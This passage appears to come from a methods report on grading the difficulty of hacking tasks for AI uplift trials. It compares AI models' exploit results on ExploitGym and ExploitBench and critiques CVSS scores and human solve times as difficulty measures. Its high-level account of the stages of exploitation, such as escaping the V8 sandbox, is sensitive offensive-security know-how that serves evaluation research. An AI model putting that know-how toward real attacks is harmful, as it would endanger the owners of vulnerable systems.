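Mitigations are seldom independent. Non-executable memory forces an attacker to rely on code already in the program, and address randomisation hides where that code is, so together they are stronger than their separate effects suggest. A mitigation may also be irrelevant to a particular bug, as a stack canary is to memory corruption outside the stack. Counting mitigations is therefore a poor way to grade a task unless someone has checked that each one blocks a route the solver would need. The CVSS severity score is cruder still, because it reduces built-in defences to little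 more than a choice between low and high attack complexity.

### The same bugs with defences off and on

ExploitGym contains 898 tasks based on real bugs: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser) and 193 in the Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues first gave seven AI models two hours per task with the main mitigations off. They then turned the mitigations on and re-ran the tasks each model had solved.

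| AI model | Solved with mitigations off | Solved again with mitigations on | Share solved again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| Four other models combined | 38 | 0 | 0% |

Weaker models lost a larger share of their successes to the mitigations. A fixed increase in each task's difficulty should reduce every model's odds of success by the same factor, but the increase on the Rasch scale is about 1.4 units for Mythos, 1.9 for GPT-5.5 and 2.9 for GPT-5.4, counting every task that wasn't re-run as a failure. The GPT-5.4 figure rests on only three successes, but the pattern suggests that a mitigation can separate strong solvers from weak ones as well as make a task harder for both.

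The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the mitigations. Each model had one attempt per task, and some of the first successes must have been lucky, so a second run would have lost some of them even with the mitigations still off. In ExploitBench, Mythos succeeded in two of three attempts on the typical bug that it managed to exploit fully. As a rough estimate, a second ExploitGym run at that rate would have kept about 105 of its 157 successes with the mitigations off, and the mitigations would account for the fall from 105 to 45.

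ExploitGym lets researchers turn mitigations on or off separately. For ordinary programs, for instance, they can turn on stack canaries without address randomisation. The published results only compare runs with the main mitigations all off and all on, so they don't show which mitigation accounted for most of the difference or whether the effects multiply.

The results also raise doubts about grading by target. Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder than ordinary programs, but with mitigations off, each model solved about the same share of tasks in both categories. Mythos solved 21% of each, while GPT-5.5 solved 14% of the ordinary programs and 15% of the V8 tasks. The models solved fewer V8 tasks in total because there were far fewer to solve. The kernel tasks were clearly harder for Mythos, which solved 6%, but only slightly harder for GPT-5.5, which solved 11%.

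The choice of bugs may explain some of this. Within V8, the models did better on bugs people had reported than on those Google's automated testing had found, perhaps because people tend to report flaws with an obvious use. Some of the remaining bugs may be impossible to exploit, since Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every task. If nobody solves a task, its technical description may not show whether it is very hard or impossible.

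### Grading how far a solver gets

ExploitBench keeps the target fixed and divides the attack into stages. It uses 41 V8 bugs, with the engine's normal mitigations on. A solver can earn up to 16 points, called flags, across five tiers. Tier 1 is the highest, unlike in Anthropic's internal five-tier scale for crashes, where it is the lowest. Each model had three attempts per bug, with up to 300 turns per attempt. A turn is one round of reasoning followed by a tool call. The last two columns count the bugs on which a model reached each tier at least once, without extra prompting.

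| Tier | What the solver has to achieve | Points | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Run the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | Make the bug have a detectable effect, such as a crash | 3 | 37 | 27 |
| 3 | Control memory inside the V8 sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 |
| 2 | Reach memory outside the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 |
| 1 | Redirect the program and run chosen code | 2 | 18 | 1 |

A pass-or-fail score would have hidden most of this. GPT-5.5 never ran its own code in these attempts (its one tier 1 result was for redirecting the program), so it would have scored zero, the same as models that could barely cause a crash. The stages show that its main obstacle was the sandbox. Several other publicly available models stalled there too, so *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later study of AI agents on long exploitation tasks, reports the share of runs that got past the sandbox as a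 separate result. It treats this single mitigation as the boundary between two levels of ability.

The best-known results differ from those in the table. The Decoder reported that Mythos averaged 9.90 points and reached the top tier on 21 bugs, while GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 points and reached it on two. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that the count of 21 combines ordinary runs with runs that included "nudges", and that the only other model to run its own code needed a proprietary scaffold (its maker's software for operating the model). The test program sends the nudges automatically, for example when a model stops before its turns run out, although the press described them as human hints.

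Nudging didn't help Mythos reach the top level, running its own code, which it did on 18 bugs without nudges and 16 with them. The combined total was 21, so it exploited only 13 bugs this way under both conditions, and even the strongest model's list of solvable bugs depended considerably on chance or prompting. Sources also disagree somewhat about who did the testing. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic had no involvement in the measurements, whereas Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say that the company ran its own models and the benchmark's developers verified the results.

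Average scores are harder to interpret than the tiers because points don't represent equal amounts of difficulty. Two of the 16 points come from running code that the patch already identifies. When UK AISI / CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench in July 2026, it scored 32%, compared with 76% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder. Despite its score, Kimi K3 achieved code execution on none of the 41 bugs, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

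Despite that zero, Kimi K3 has some ability in memory corruption. The security company Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved several short, self-contained tasks, including some in memory corruption and browser exploitation. The memory corruption tasks it solved were different from those on which it scored zero, even though the bug class was the same.

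The stages aren't evenly spaced either. Mythos took an average of 63 turns to reach tier 5, 139 to reach tier 3 and 206 to reach tier 2, a smaller increase than the roughly tenfold rise per step that Lee and Brumley describe. These averages include only the runs that reached each tier, so they understate how hard the upper tiers are. Runs also don't always reach the tiers in order. In one run that Lee and Brumley describe in detail, Mythos gained control of memory inside the sandbox before it produced the crash that belongs to the tier below.

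Bug class still mattered within this single target. Several of the weaker models reached tier 3 on bugs in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format for web pages, but none reached it on bugs in the JavaScript translator mentioned earlier. The translator bugs require reasoning about several rounds of automatic code changes and when each happens. Lee and Brumley conclude that bug class largely stops predicting success once a model is as strong as Mythos, but the evidence is thin. Of Mythos's 18 full successes, six were WebAssembly bugs and three were translator bugs, but the other nine belong to a "historical" group that isn't defined by bug class.

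Results for V8 also differ between the two benchmarks. With the sandbox on, Mythos achieved code execution on 18 of 41 bugs (44%) in ExploitBench but only 17 of 185 (9%) in ExploitGym, an almost fivefold difference in success rate. ExploitBench provided the patch and allowed three attempts, and the two projects chose their bugs differently and set different limits on effort. Knowing that a task uses a V8 bug with the sandbox on is therefore not enough to place it in a precise difficulty tier.

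### Checking the grades against people

The main advantage of grading by technical properties is that researchers can vary one property at a time. They can build the same program with and without address randomisation, or give the source code to only one group. If everything else stays the same and participants are randomly assigned, the difference in solve rates measures the effect of that property. Researchers can't isolate the effect this way with two unrelated CTF challenges, which usually differ in many ways.

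The software has to stay the same too. Lee and Brumley pinned the version of every component because updates can change how a bug behaves or stop an exploit from working. If a research team rebuilds a task a year later, its difficulty may no longer match its grade.

Both benchmarks rank tasks by what AI models can do alone, and neither measured how people perform. AI results can be a misleading guide to how hard a task is for people. Most of the human participants failed the RAND challenges, for example, but a later AI agent did not. A large codebase might exhaust a person but barely slow an AI model that reads quickly. Experts' impressions of a bug aren't a safe substitute. Lee and Brumley report cases in which experienced exploit developers expected a much lower tier to be achievable than the one Mythos reached. In one, the model carried out a plan that Lee and another specialist had privately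 dismissed as too complex to work reliably.

A small pilot with unaided people from the intended population can catch the worst grading errors. Suppose ten novices try a task that its designers believe is close to the ideal difficulty for an AI that adds one unit of ability, meaning 38% of novices could solve it unaided. If the designers are right, the chance that all ten fail is less than 1%. If only 5% of novices can solve it, that chance is 60%. Ten people are too few to measure the solve rate precisely, but if all ten fail, the task almost certainly belongs in a harder tier than its description suggested.

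## Grading by CVSS and exploitability scores

Most publicly known vulnerabilities already have a severity score, so researchers could sort tasks by score instead of running a pilot. The score usually comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, the non-profit association of security response teams that owns CVSS, labels scores of 9.0 and above "critical". Organisations use the scores to help decide which flaws to fix first. The scores combine the damage a flaw could do with how easy it is to exploit, which makes sense for prioritising fixes, but only ease of exploitation is relevant to grading tasks by difficulty.

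### Harm and ease in one number

Version 3.1 was still the most widely used in 2024, according to *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024). For a flaw whose effects stay within one security boundary, the main score is the sum of an impact part and an exploitability part, rounded up to one decimal place. The impact part is

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

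where C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. Impact can contribute up to 5.9 points and exploitability up to 3.9, so harm counts for more than ease.

A flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit but that leaks only a little data has a CVSS score of 5.3, while one that gives total control but requires an administrator's account and difficult conditions scores 6.6. Treating higher scores as a sign of easier tasks would put these two in the wrong order.

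Real flaws of the same type can also have different CVSS scores but the same exploitability subscore. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on AI hacking agents, lists the tasks in AutoPenBench, a set of practice attacks. Two of the tasks based on published vulnerabilities involve path traversal, in which an outsider accesses files outside the folder a server is meant to share. The flaw in Grafana, a monitoring tool, scores 7.5 and the one in the Apache web server scores 9.8, but both have an exploitability subscore of 3.9. The Apache flaw scores higher because it can give an attacker control of the server, whereas the Grafana flaw only exposes files.

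### Calculating exploitability

Using the exploitability part alone removes the problem of harm. The version 3.1 formula is

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

A higher result means an easier attack. Raters choose a value for each factor, and FIRST's specification supplies the weights.

| Factor | What it describes | Weights |
|---|---|---|
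| Attack vector | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

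The easiest combination gives 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.9. The next table applies the formula to some invented bugs.

| Bug | Vector | Complexity | Privileges | User interaction | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple injection on a public web page | Network | Low | None | None | 3.9 |
| Memory corruption in a hardened server, where a finished exploit works every time | Network | Low | None | None | 3.9 |
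| Server bug that depends on winning a timing race | Network | High | None | None | 2.2 |
| Web bug that needs a victim to click a link | Network | Low | None | Required | 2.8 |
| Simple injection behind an ordinary login | Network | Low | Low | None | 2.8 |
| Wrongly set file permission that gives a local user full control | Local | Low | Low | None | 1.8 |

A beginner with a tutorial might exploit the simple injection in an afternoon, while the hardened server could take a specialist weeks, yet both get the maximum score. The file permission flaw may take a single command to exploit, but its score makes it look harder than either.

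The formula's 48 possible combinations of ratings also produce only 21 different values after rounding. The 12 combinations for network attacks, which include most web tasks, produce nine. Needing an ordinary account and needing a victim's click have the same weight, so swapping one for the other doesn't change the score.

### Why the formula leaves out skill

FIRST instructs raters to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target's configuration and default defences. If an exploit works reliably once it exists, they rate its complexity as low, regardless of the attacker's knowledge or capabilities. The rating therefore leaves out the work of finding the flaw and much of the work of writing the exploit, which may be most of what trial participants have to do.

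Finding the bug can account for much of a task's difficulty. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), AI agents attacked web applications with different amounts of information. Most did substantially better when they had the address of the vulnerable page, although the bug and its CVSS score were the same.

FIRST's working group chose the CVSS weights to match severity levels, not measurements of effort. It sorted combinations of ratings for real vulnerabilities into those levels, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced them, accepting deviations of up to half a point. A high-complexity bug has 57% of the exploitability score of an otherwise identical low-complexity one, but this doesn't mean that 57% as many people could exploit it.

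Three of the four factors also lose much of their meaning in a trial. Attack vector matters in the real world because more people can reach a server over the internet than can physically access it, but in a trial researchers connect every participant to the target. If the task requires privileges, they can hand out an account, and if it requires user interaction, they can replace the victim with a program that clicks the link. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) simulated victims in this way for its web hacking tasks. The fourth factor, attack complexity, has only two possible values.

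### What version 4.0 repairs

CVSS version 3.1 uses a single complexity rating for both deliberate defences and incidental obstacles. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, separates them. Attack complexity now covers built-in security measures, such as address randomisation, and secrets that the attacker must obtain for each target. A new rating, attack requirements, covers conditions that nobody added for security, such as a timing race or the need to be on the network between the victim and the server.

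This corrects the worst comparison in the table above. If an exploit for the hardened server has to get past address randomisation, its attack complexity is high even if the finished exploit works every time, while the simple injection's stays low. The timing race moves to the attack requirements metric. Version 4.0 also distinguishes between a victim who merely opens a page and one who has to take a deliberate step, such as dismissing a warning. It has 144 possible ways to describe how easy a vulnerability is to exploit, up from 48.

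CVSS 4.0 describes the obstacles to an attack better, but its new complexity rating still has only two levels, so one weak mitigation can count the same as several strong ones, even though their effects can multiply. The specification also excludes the time and number of attempts an attacker would need, and raters now assume perfect knowledge of the vulnerability.

### Disagreement between raters

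People who apply the same rules to the same flaw often reach different scores. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users, each of whom rated four of eight common flaws under version 3.1. For a flaw in Google's Chrome browser, about 70% chose "network" as the attack vector and 30% chose "local". For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that a malicious document triggers, about 60% chose "local" and 40% chose "network". If a flaw requires user interaction but is otherwise rated as easy to exploit as possible, changing the attack vector from "network" to "local" lowers its exploitability score from 2.8 to 1.8, on a scale that ends at 3.9.

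Individuals weren't consistent over time either. When 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again nine months later, 68% of them gave different severity ratings. Wunder and colleagues chose flaws and factors that experienced raters found troublesome, so disagreement over an average flaw may be smaller. But in an earlier study by Holm and Afridi, which used flaws chosen mostly at random and the older CVSS version 2, 38% of ratings differed in severity from those in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue.

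Databases can also publish different scores for the same flaw. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) cites one that scores 8.8 in the NVD and 5.5 in the database of the security company Snyk. If a team set the line between tiers at 7.0, the tier of a task based on this flaw would depend on which database the team used.

### Forty critical tasks

CVE-Bench shows how much difficulty can vary within one severity label. Zhu and colleagues selected 40 web application CVEs (entries in the public list of known vulnerabilities) from the NVD, all with CVSS scores of at least 9.0. Setting up a vulnerable application and reproducing its exploit typically took between 5 and 24 person-hours. That time varied almost fivefold among tasks with nearly the same score, though it is an imperfect measure of difficulty because it includes installing the software and the team could use published exploits.

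The paper's severity table covers 39 of the tasks and lists 21 of them with scores above 9.6 and no higher than 9.8. Only one combination of CVSS 3.1 ratings produces a score in that range: the easiest value for every exploitability factor, a high loss on all three impact measures, and no effect beyond the original security boundary. All 21 tasks must have identical ratings, so they can't be ordered by their overall scores or by the individual ratings behind them.

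The tasks were not equally difficult for AI agents. *PenForge* (2026) tested a system that builds specialised hacking agents as it works, giving it five attempts at each task without a description of the flaw. It solved 12 of the 40 at least once. *CyberEvolver* lists the system's success rate per attempt as 20.5%, or 41 successes in 200 attempts. If every task had been equally hard, five attempts at that rate would have solved about 27 tasks. The system succeeded on about two thirds of its attempts at 12 tasks and never on the other 28. Three older agent systems solved four, four and one of the same tasks. These results are strong evidence that "critical" covers more than one level of difficulty, though they don't show which tasks people would find hard.

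The label is also a poor guide to whether a task is near the floor or the ceiling. *CyberEvolver* reports that the best original CVE-Bench results, from March 2025, were 10% of tasks solved without a description of the flaw and 12.5% with one, after five attempts. The CVE-Bench paper gives a highest figure of 13% in its abstract but 25% in its results. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had a 90% success rate on 34 of the tasks, with one attempt per task and no description or source code.

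That 90% may be somewhat too high, because OpenAI used the first version of the benchmark. An audit later found that this version's grader could count an injection as successful when the attack text appeared in a log, even if the database hadn't executed it. This and another grading fault have since been fixed. Even so, the tasks' severity scores can't explain a change from mostly failing to mostly succeeding in under a year.

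As in ExploitGym, a solver may exploit a bug other than the one that was scored. Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that was told about one injection flaw in a payroll application but broke in through a different, easier one in the login form.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a different grading rule for 20 new tasks in the CVE-Bench format. An easy task takes one or two requests and no login, once the solver has identified the application. A medium task might require a chain of two to four steps, a guess at a default password or an unusual input. These grades are still technical judgements, but they describe the solver's work, which a severity score mostly doesn't.

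### Which flaws attackers use

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also managed by FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published vulnerability within the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), by the system's developers, reports that their machine-learning model was 82% better than earlier versions at distinguishing flaws exploited in real attacks from the rest. EPSS's inputs include past attacks, the affected product and whether demonstration code is available, according to Cyberwarzone's *What is EPSS?*.

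EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability, which CVSS doesn't. SecPod, a security vendor, says in its guide *What Is EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System)?* that attackers ever exploit only 2% to 7% of published vulnerabilities, so a critical CVSS score is a poor predictor of attack. But neither score measures the skill needed to write an exploit. A trivial injection may have a very low EPSS score if the program has only fifty users and attackers have little interest in it. A browser flaw that took specialists months to exploit may have a high one, because browsers have billions of users and criminals can now buy the finished exploit.

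Lists of known exploited vulnerabilities, such as the KEV catalogue kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, have the same limitation. They record that somebody used a flaw, which could mean one highly skilled team or thousands of people running the same tool. A listing is still useful to a trial designer because it shows that the flaw can be exploited, so a task that faithfully reproduces the attack conditions isn't impossible.

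### When the exploit is already public

A task can suddenly become much easier when someone publishes a working exploit. Participants with web access then only have to find the exploit, install it and make it work on the target, instead of writing their own. That could make the task feasible for novices who would otherwise nearly all fail, or so easy for specialists that nearly all succeed. It also changes what the trial measures, because AI that helps people run an existing exploit may not help them much in writing a new one.

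CVSS version 3.1 has an optional adjustment for the availability of exploit code, although published scores usually omit it. It multiplies the main score by 0.91 if no exploit code exists, 0.94 for a proof of concept (code that demonstrates the flaw but may need skilled modification), 0.97 for code that works in most situations, and 1 for code that works reliably. The adjustment is small, so a flaw that scores 9.8 with a reliable public exploit would score 9.0 with no exploit code, which is still critical.

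*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) found that a supplied proof of concept had a much larger effect for AI agents attacking operating-system flaws. The agents succeeded in 37 of 495 runs (7.5%) without one and 113 of 495 (22.8%) with one. On the Rasch scale, the proof of concept made the tasks about 1.3 units easier, slightly more than the AI assistance did in the earlier illustration. More than three quarters of the runs with a proof of concept still failed, so "an exploit is public" can describe very different amounts of help.

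Blocking the relevant websites doesn't fully solve the problem, because an AI model may have learned a public exploit during training. The AI group would then have information that the control group could have found with an ordinary search, and the trial would exaggerate what AI adds. The kernel study acknowledges that prior knowledge may have helped its agents even without the supplied code. It couldn't check this by comparing older and newer flaws, because only three distinct flaws were published after the training cutoffs of the models that attempted them.

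Researchers testing exploit writing need flaws with no public exploit, or programs modified so that the public exploit fails. If they are testing what novices can do with existing tools, they can leave the exploit available to both groups. In either case, they should search again for public code just before the trial, because code published since the pilot may have made a task easier.

### What the scores are good for

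CVSS scores are public, take little work to produce, and cover a huge number of flaws. Users told Wunder and colleagues that an assessment takes about five minutes on average. Although 85% of them considered the ratings inconsistent, 80% found the system useful. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could produce the ratings from written descriptions of more than 31,000 flaws, which would reduce the work further. People may disagree about the ratings, but anyone who starts with the same ratings gets the same score.

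If a trial publishes the individual CVSS ratings for every task, with the version and source, readers can see whether participants needed an account, whether a simulated victim was involved, and how serious a successful attack would have been. Researchers interested in severe attacks can use the impact ratings to help exclude trivial flaws. An EPSS score or a listing in an exploited-vulnerability catalogue adds evidence that attackers care about the flaw, provided the researchers record the date they looked it up.

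Designers can also use the ratings to form hypotheses about difficulty. They might expect fewer people to solve tasks with high attack complexity, then test this by comparing unaided solve rates or the times skilled people need. Until someone has made that comparison, "critical" and "medium" tiers describe the flaws, and either tier could be harder for participants.

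## Grading by human solve time and expert judgement

Timing people is the most direct way to find out how much work a task involves. A task that takes a specialist ten minutes is presumably easier than one that takes ten hours, and readers outside the field can understand the comparison. But some published solve times come from the fastest of several thousand teams, some from a typical competitor, and some from a paid professional working alone. Many are experts' estimates for tasks nobody has been timed on.

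### The fastest team

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) grades 40 challenges from four CTF competitions, held between 2022 and 2024, by first solve time, which is how long the fastest team in the competition took to solve each one. The times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, a 747-fold difference, and are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

Other evaluators, including OpenAI, had sorted CTF challenges by whether the competition was for high-school students, university students or professionals. This method is coarse: all 40 Cybench challenges come from professional-level competitions, but the fastest team's solve time ranges from two minutes to a whole day.

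Zhang and colleagues call their difficulty ratings objective because the ratings are based on human teams' performance. A first solve also proves that a task is possible. First solve time was a good guide to what AI could do in 2024. Without hints, models that year solved no task with a first solve time above 11 minutes, while most attempts at the quicker tasks succeeded.

First solve time, though, depends on how many teams compete. Suppose solve times for a challenge follow a log-normal distribution, with a median of four hours and about two thirds of teams taking between two and eight hours. The fastest of ten teams will typically finish in about 83 minutes, the fastest of a hundred in about 42, and the fastest of a thousand in about 25. A researcher who graded by first solve time might therefore put the same challenge in three different tiers. Cybench combines competitions that may have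 differed greatly in size. One was the 2024 edition of Cyber Apocalypse, an event that attracted 8,129 teams the following year.

Team members also work in parallel, so an hour of a five-person team's time could mean five hours of work, or one hour by the member who knew that kind of bug while the others worked on something else. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* deals with this by defining its "hacking horizon" as the time a top professional team of five would need. Most published solve times don't include the team's size.

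First solve times can also overstate how long a task takes, because the clock usually starts when the organisers release a challenge and so includes sleep, meals and time spent on other challenges. Teams may also leave an unappealing challenge until the second day. The hardest Cybench task has a first solve time of 24 hours and 54 minutes, but probably nobody worked on it continuously for that long. Since the fastest team's skill shortens first solve times and time away from the task lengthens them, researchers can't correct them by multiplying them all by the same number.

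### The median participant

According to Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Hack The Box, the company that runs Cyber Apocalypse, measures how long the median participant takes from first downloading a challenge's files or starting its practice system to submitting the flag. This excludes the time before they began but includes breaks, and someone who downloads every file on the first morning will appear to have spent days on whatever they attempt last.

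A participant who never submits a flag has no solve time. Of the 8,129 teams that registered for Cyber Apocalypse in 2025, 3,994 solved at least one challenge. The other 51% contributed nothing to any solve time, although some of them may never have played. Leaving out participants who don't solve a task can reverse the difficulty order of two tasks. If 80% of participants solve one challenge in a median time of 50 minutes, and 2%, all very strong players, solve another in a median of 40 minutes, the second challenge looks easier by median time.

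Petrov and Volkov used human times from the competition to calculate a "time horizon" for AI, a measure developed by METR, a research non-profit. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long a human expert would take on each task, then fit a logistic curve to the AI's results. In its simplest form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(ln h − ln t)))

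where t is the human time for the task, k sets the steepness of the curve, and h is the horizon, the human time at which the AI succeeds half the time. This is the S-shaped curve of the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Going from one hour to two therefore counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from four hours to eight.

The horizon in Cyber Apocalypse was about one hour, but that figure depends on whose solve times it is based on. The event was open to everyone from casual players to professionals, so Petrov and Volkov used leaderboard positions to decide which teams counted as experts. When they repeated the calculation with different percentages of top teams, the horizon changed but stayed within a similar order of magnitude. The reference group is easy to confuse, and even Petrov and Volkov describe the result as an hour of a median participant's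 effort when the curve they plot uses the times of the top 1% of teams.

That stability is reassuring for tracking AI progress over several years, in which horizons have grown many times over, but it is less helpful for designing a trial. A threefold error is within an order of magnitude, but it can mean that most participants can't finish a task that was expected to fit comfortably into a four-hour session.

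### Paid professionals

Researchers can avoid the problems of competitions by paying professionals to work alone under observation, but few have done so. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, calculated horizons from five sets of tasks, with human times from half a second to 25 hours. Those times were either first solves from competitions or AI-assisted estimates. Commenters on the LessWrong version objected that competing teams may split up the work and that the fastest group isn't a typical expert. Peters agreed that this might have made his horizons too short. In *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), he listed the AI-assisted estimates among the work's limitations and planned to pay a security expert for better ones, which he would check against first solve times.

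The project led to Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, and to a larger study in 2026. The study covered 291 tasks and involved ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus Research has published the dataset, so other researchers can examine or reuse the times.

They still need to check which times somebody measured. *Think Fast*, a 2026 paper on how well AI models do without writing out their reasoning, reused a set of 127 short exercises in writing terminal commands from the data. The paper reports measured times for 36 of them (28%). These exercises take between one second and six minutes, so they are the quickest kind to time.

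When several professionals had recorded times for the same exercise, the dataset's users took the geometric mean, which suits a logarithmic scale. If one expert needs one minute and another needs nine, the geometric mean is three minutes and the ordinary average is five. The geometric mean gives less weight to a single very slow attempt, but with only two or three people per task, the result still depends heavily on who they were.

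Solve times also depend on how professionals are matched to tasks. Lyptus Research's recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered them tasks suited to their skills. This is sensible because experts are expensive, and a web specialist might spend days on a memory corruption task and make little progress. But it means that a "four-hour" task takes four hours for someone who already works on that kind of problem, and an experienced specialist in another area may need much longer. Peters points out that the time for very short tasks depends largely on how often the expert has done the same thing before.

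Different methods can produce very different times for the same tasks. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a third-party summary of the Lyptus study, lists the Cybench tasks at between 37 minutes and 6.3 hours, a tenfold range, compared with 747-fold for first solve times. The figures are second-hand, and Lyptus may have left out some of the tasks. But a narrower range is plausible at both ends. A professional working alone will seldom match a two-minute record, and an estimate of working time excludes any sleep included in a 25-hour first solve. Estimators may also avoid extreme answers, which would make the hardest tasks look too easy.

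Timing professionals is expensive. Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent*, a recruitment notice for a study at Stanford, offers experts $2,000 for about ten hours. At that rate, ten timings of one ten-hour task would cost $20,000. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a cheaper approach: predicting human times from the performance of AI models. This could work well for tracking AI progress, but it would be a risky way to choose tasks for an uplift trial. The method assumes that tasks which are hard for AI models are also slow for people. That assumption failed badly for the RAND challenges, which were hard for people but easy for a later agent.

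### How AISI sets difficulty

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its hacking tasks by the skill and experience a human would need and by how long an expert would take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes four levels of skill and experience, from novice to expert. An apprentice-level task requires less than a year of experience, and an expert-level task typically requires more than ten years. The practitioner level lies between these two, so it could cover anything from about one year to ten.

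Years of experience measure skill only loosely. Someone may have defended company networks for ten years without writing an exploit, while a keen entrant in hacking competitions may have written dozens in two years. The levels are still useful because they separate tasks that need specialised knowledge from tasks that only need time.

According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by May 2026 AISI had timed human experts on over a third of its "narrow" tasks, which are self-contained exercises in skills such as web exploitation. Experts estimated the times for the rest, and AISI acknowledges that these estimates could be too high or too low. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has few human timings for any of the six.

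The evidence is therefore weakest for the hardest tasks. On the logarithmic scale, mistaking a four-hour task for an eight-hour one is as large an error as mistaking a five-minute task for a ten-minute one. Such errors tend to cancel out across dozens of short tasks but may not across six long ones. Cost is an obvious reason for the weaker evidence, since timing ten experts on each of the six long tasks would cost at least $96,000 at the Stanford rate.

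Estimates for longer attack chains can differ considerably. In a comparison of models released up to February 2026, AISI estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The later joint assessment by the British and American institutes gave roughly 20 hours for what appears to be the same chain. Both estimates are reasonable, but a task with a 16-hour limit would look feasible only under the first.

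The steps also take very unequal amounts of time. AISI estimates that an expert would need about six of the 14 hours for the first 22 steps, which leaves eight hours for the last ten. That averages about 16 minutes per step for the first 22 and 48 minutes for the last ten. A participant who completed the first 22 steps would have finished 69% of the steps but only about 43% of the estimated work.

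AISI responds to criticism of human timings by arguing that, despite their faults, they measure difficulty more objectively than the alternatives. This is true for the tasks it has timed, because another team can repeat a timing with other experts and see whether the result holds, whereas a severity score or a list of defences doesn't record what anyone managed to do. The argument doesn't apply to most of AISI's tasks, which have only estimates. Experts can misjudge novices in particular, as the overoptimistic forecasts for the large biology trial showed.

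### How times change with the people timed

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* contains a rare set of solve times for people of different skill on the same tasks. The times come from a survey of 29 people who had tried challenges from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge. They rated their own skill and reported how long they had spent on each of five tasks. The study's main subject, a student with IT experience who was new to hacking, attempted the same tasks with an AI agent. The table shows the results for CorpoFeed, a memory corruption task that the organisers had labelled suitable for beginners.

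| Self-rated level | Tried the task | Solved it | Reported a time | Average hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Intermediate | 8 | 8 | 7 | 1.69 |
| Advanced | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Expert | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Novice with an AI agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7.0 |

Average times fall as skill rises, and beginners seem to need about five times as long as experts. But the samples are very small, and times vary widely within them. The intermediate participants' times ranged from six minutes to six hours. Respondents were also recalling work from the previous year, and only 31% said they had never used AI for hacking, so some of these times may reflect AI help.

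The study's mean time to solution for beginners is misleading. In the published survey data, two of the three beginners who gave a time stopped after four hours each without solving the task. The third solved it in an hour, the same time as the advanced participant. If the study had averaged only successful attempts, as competitions do, beginners would have appeared faster than intermediates. Including the failures makes the average more plausible, but it then partly measures how long people persisted before giving up.

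The study gives experts a mean time to solution of one hour on KDF_Dream, an encryption task that the organisers labelled medium. That figure is based on one person who, according to the survey data, tried a single approach for an hour and didn't solve the task. The only person who solved it was an intermediate participant, who took four hours. The study's table of solve rates counts the expert's attempt as a success, but the table's overall rate, one success among four people, agrees with the survey data. A researcher who relied on the one-hour figure would put KDF_Dream in a tier that is much too easy.

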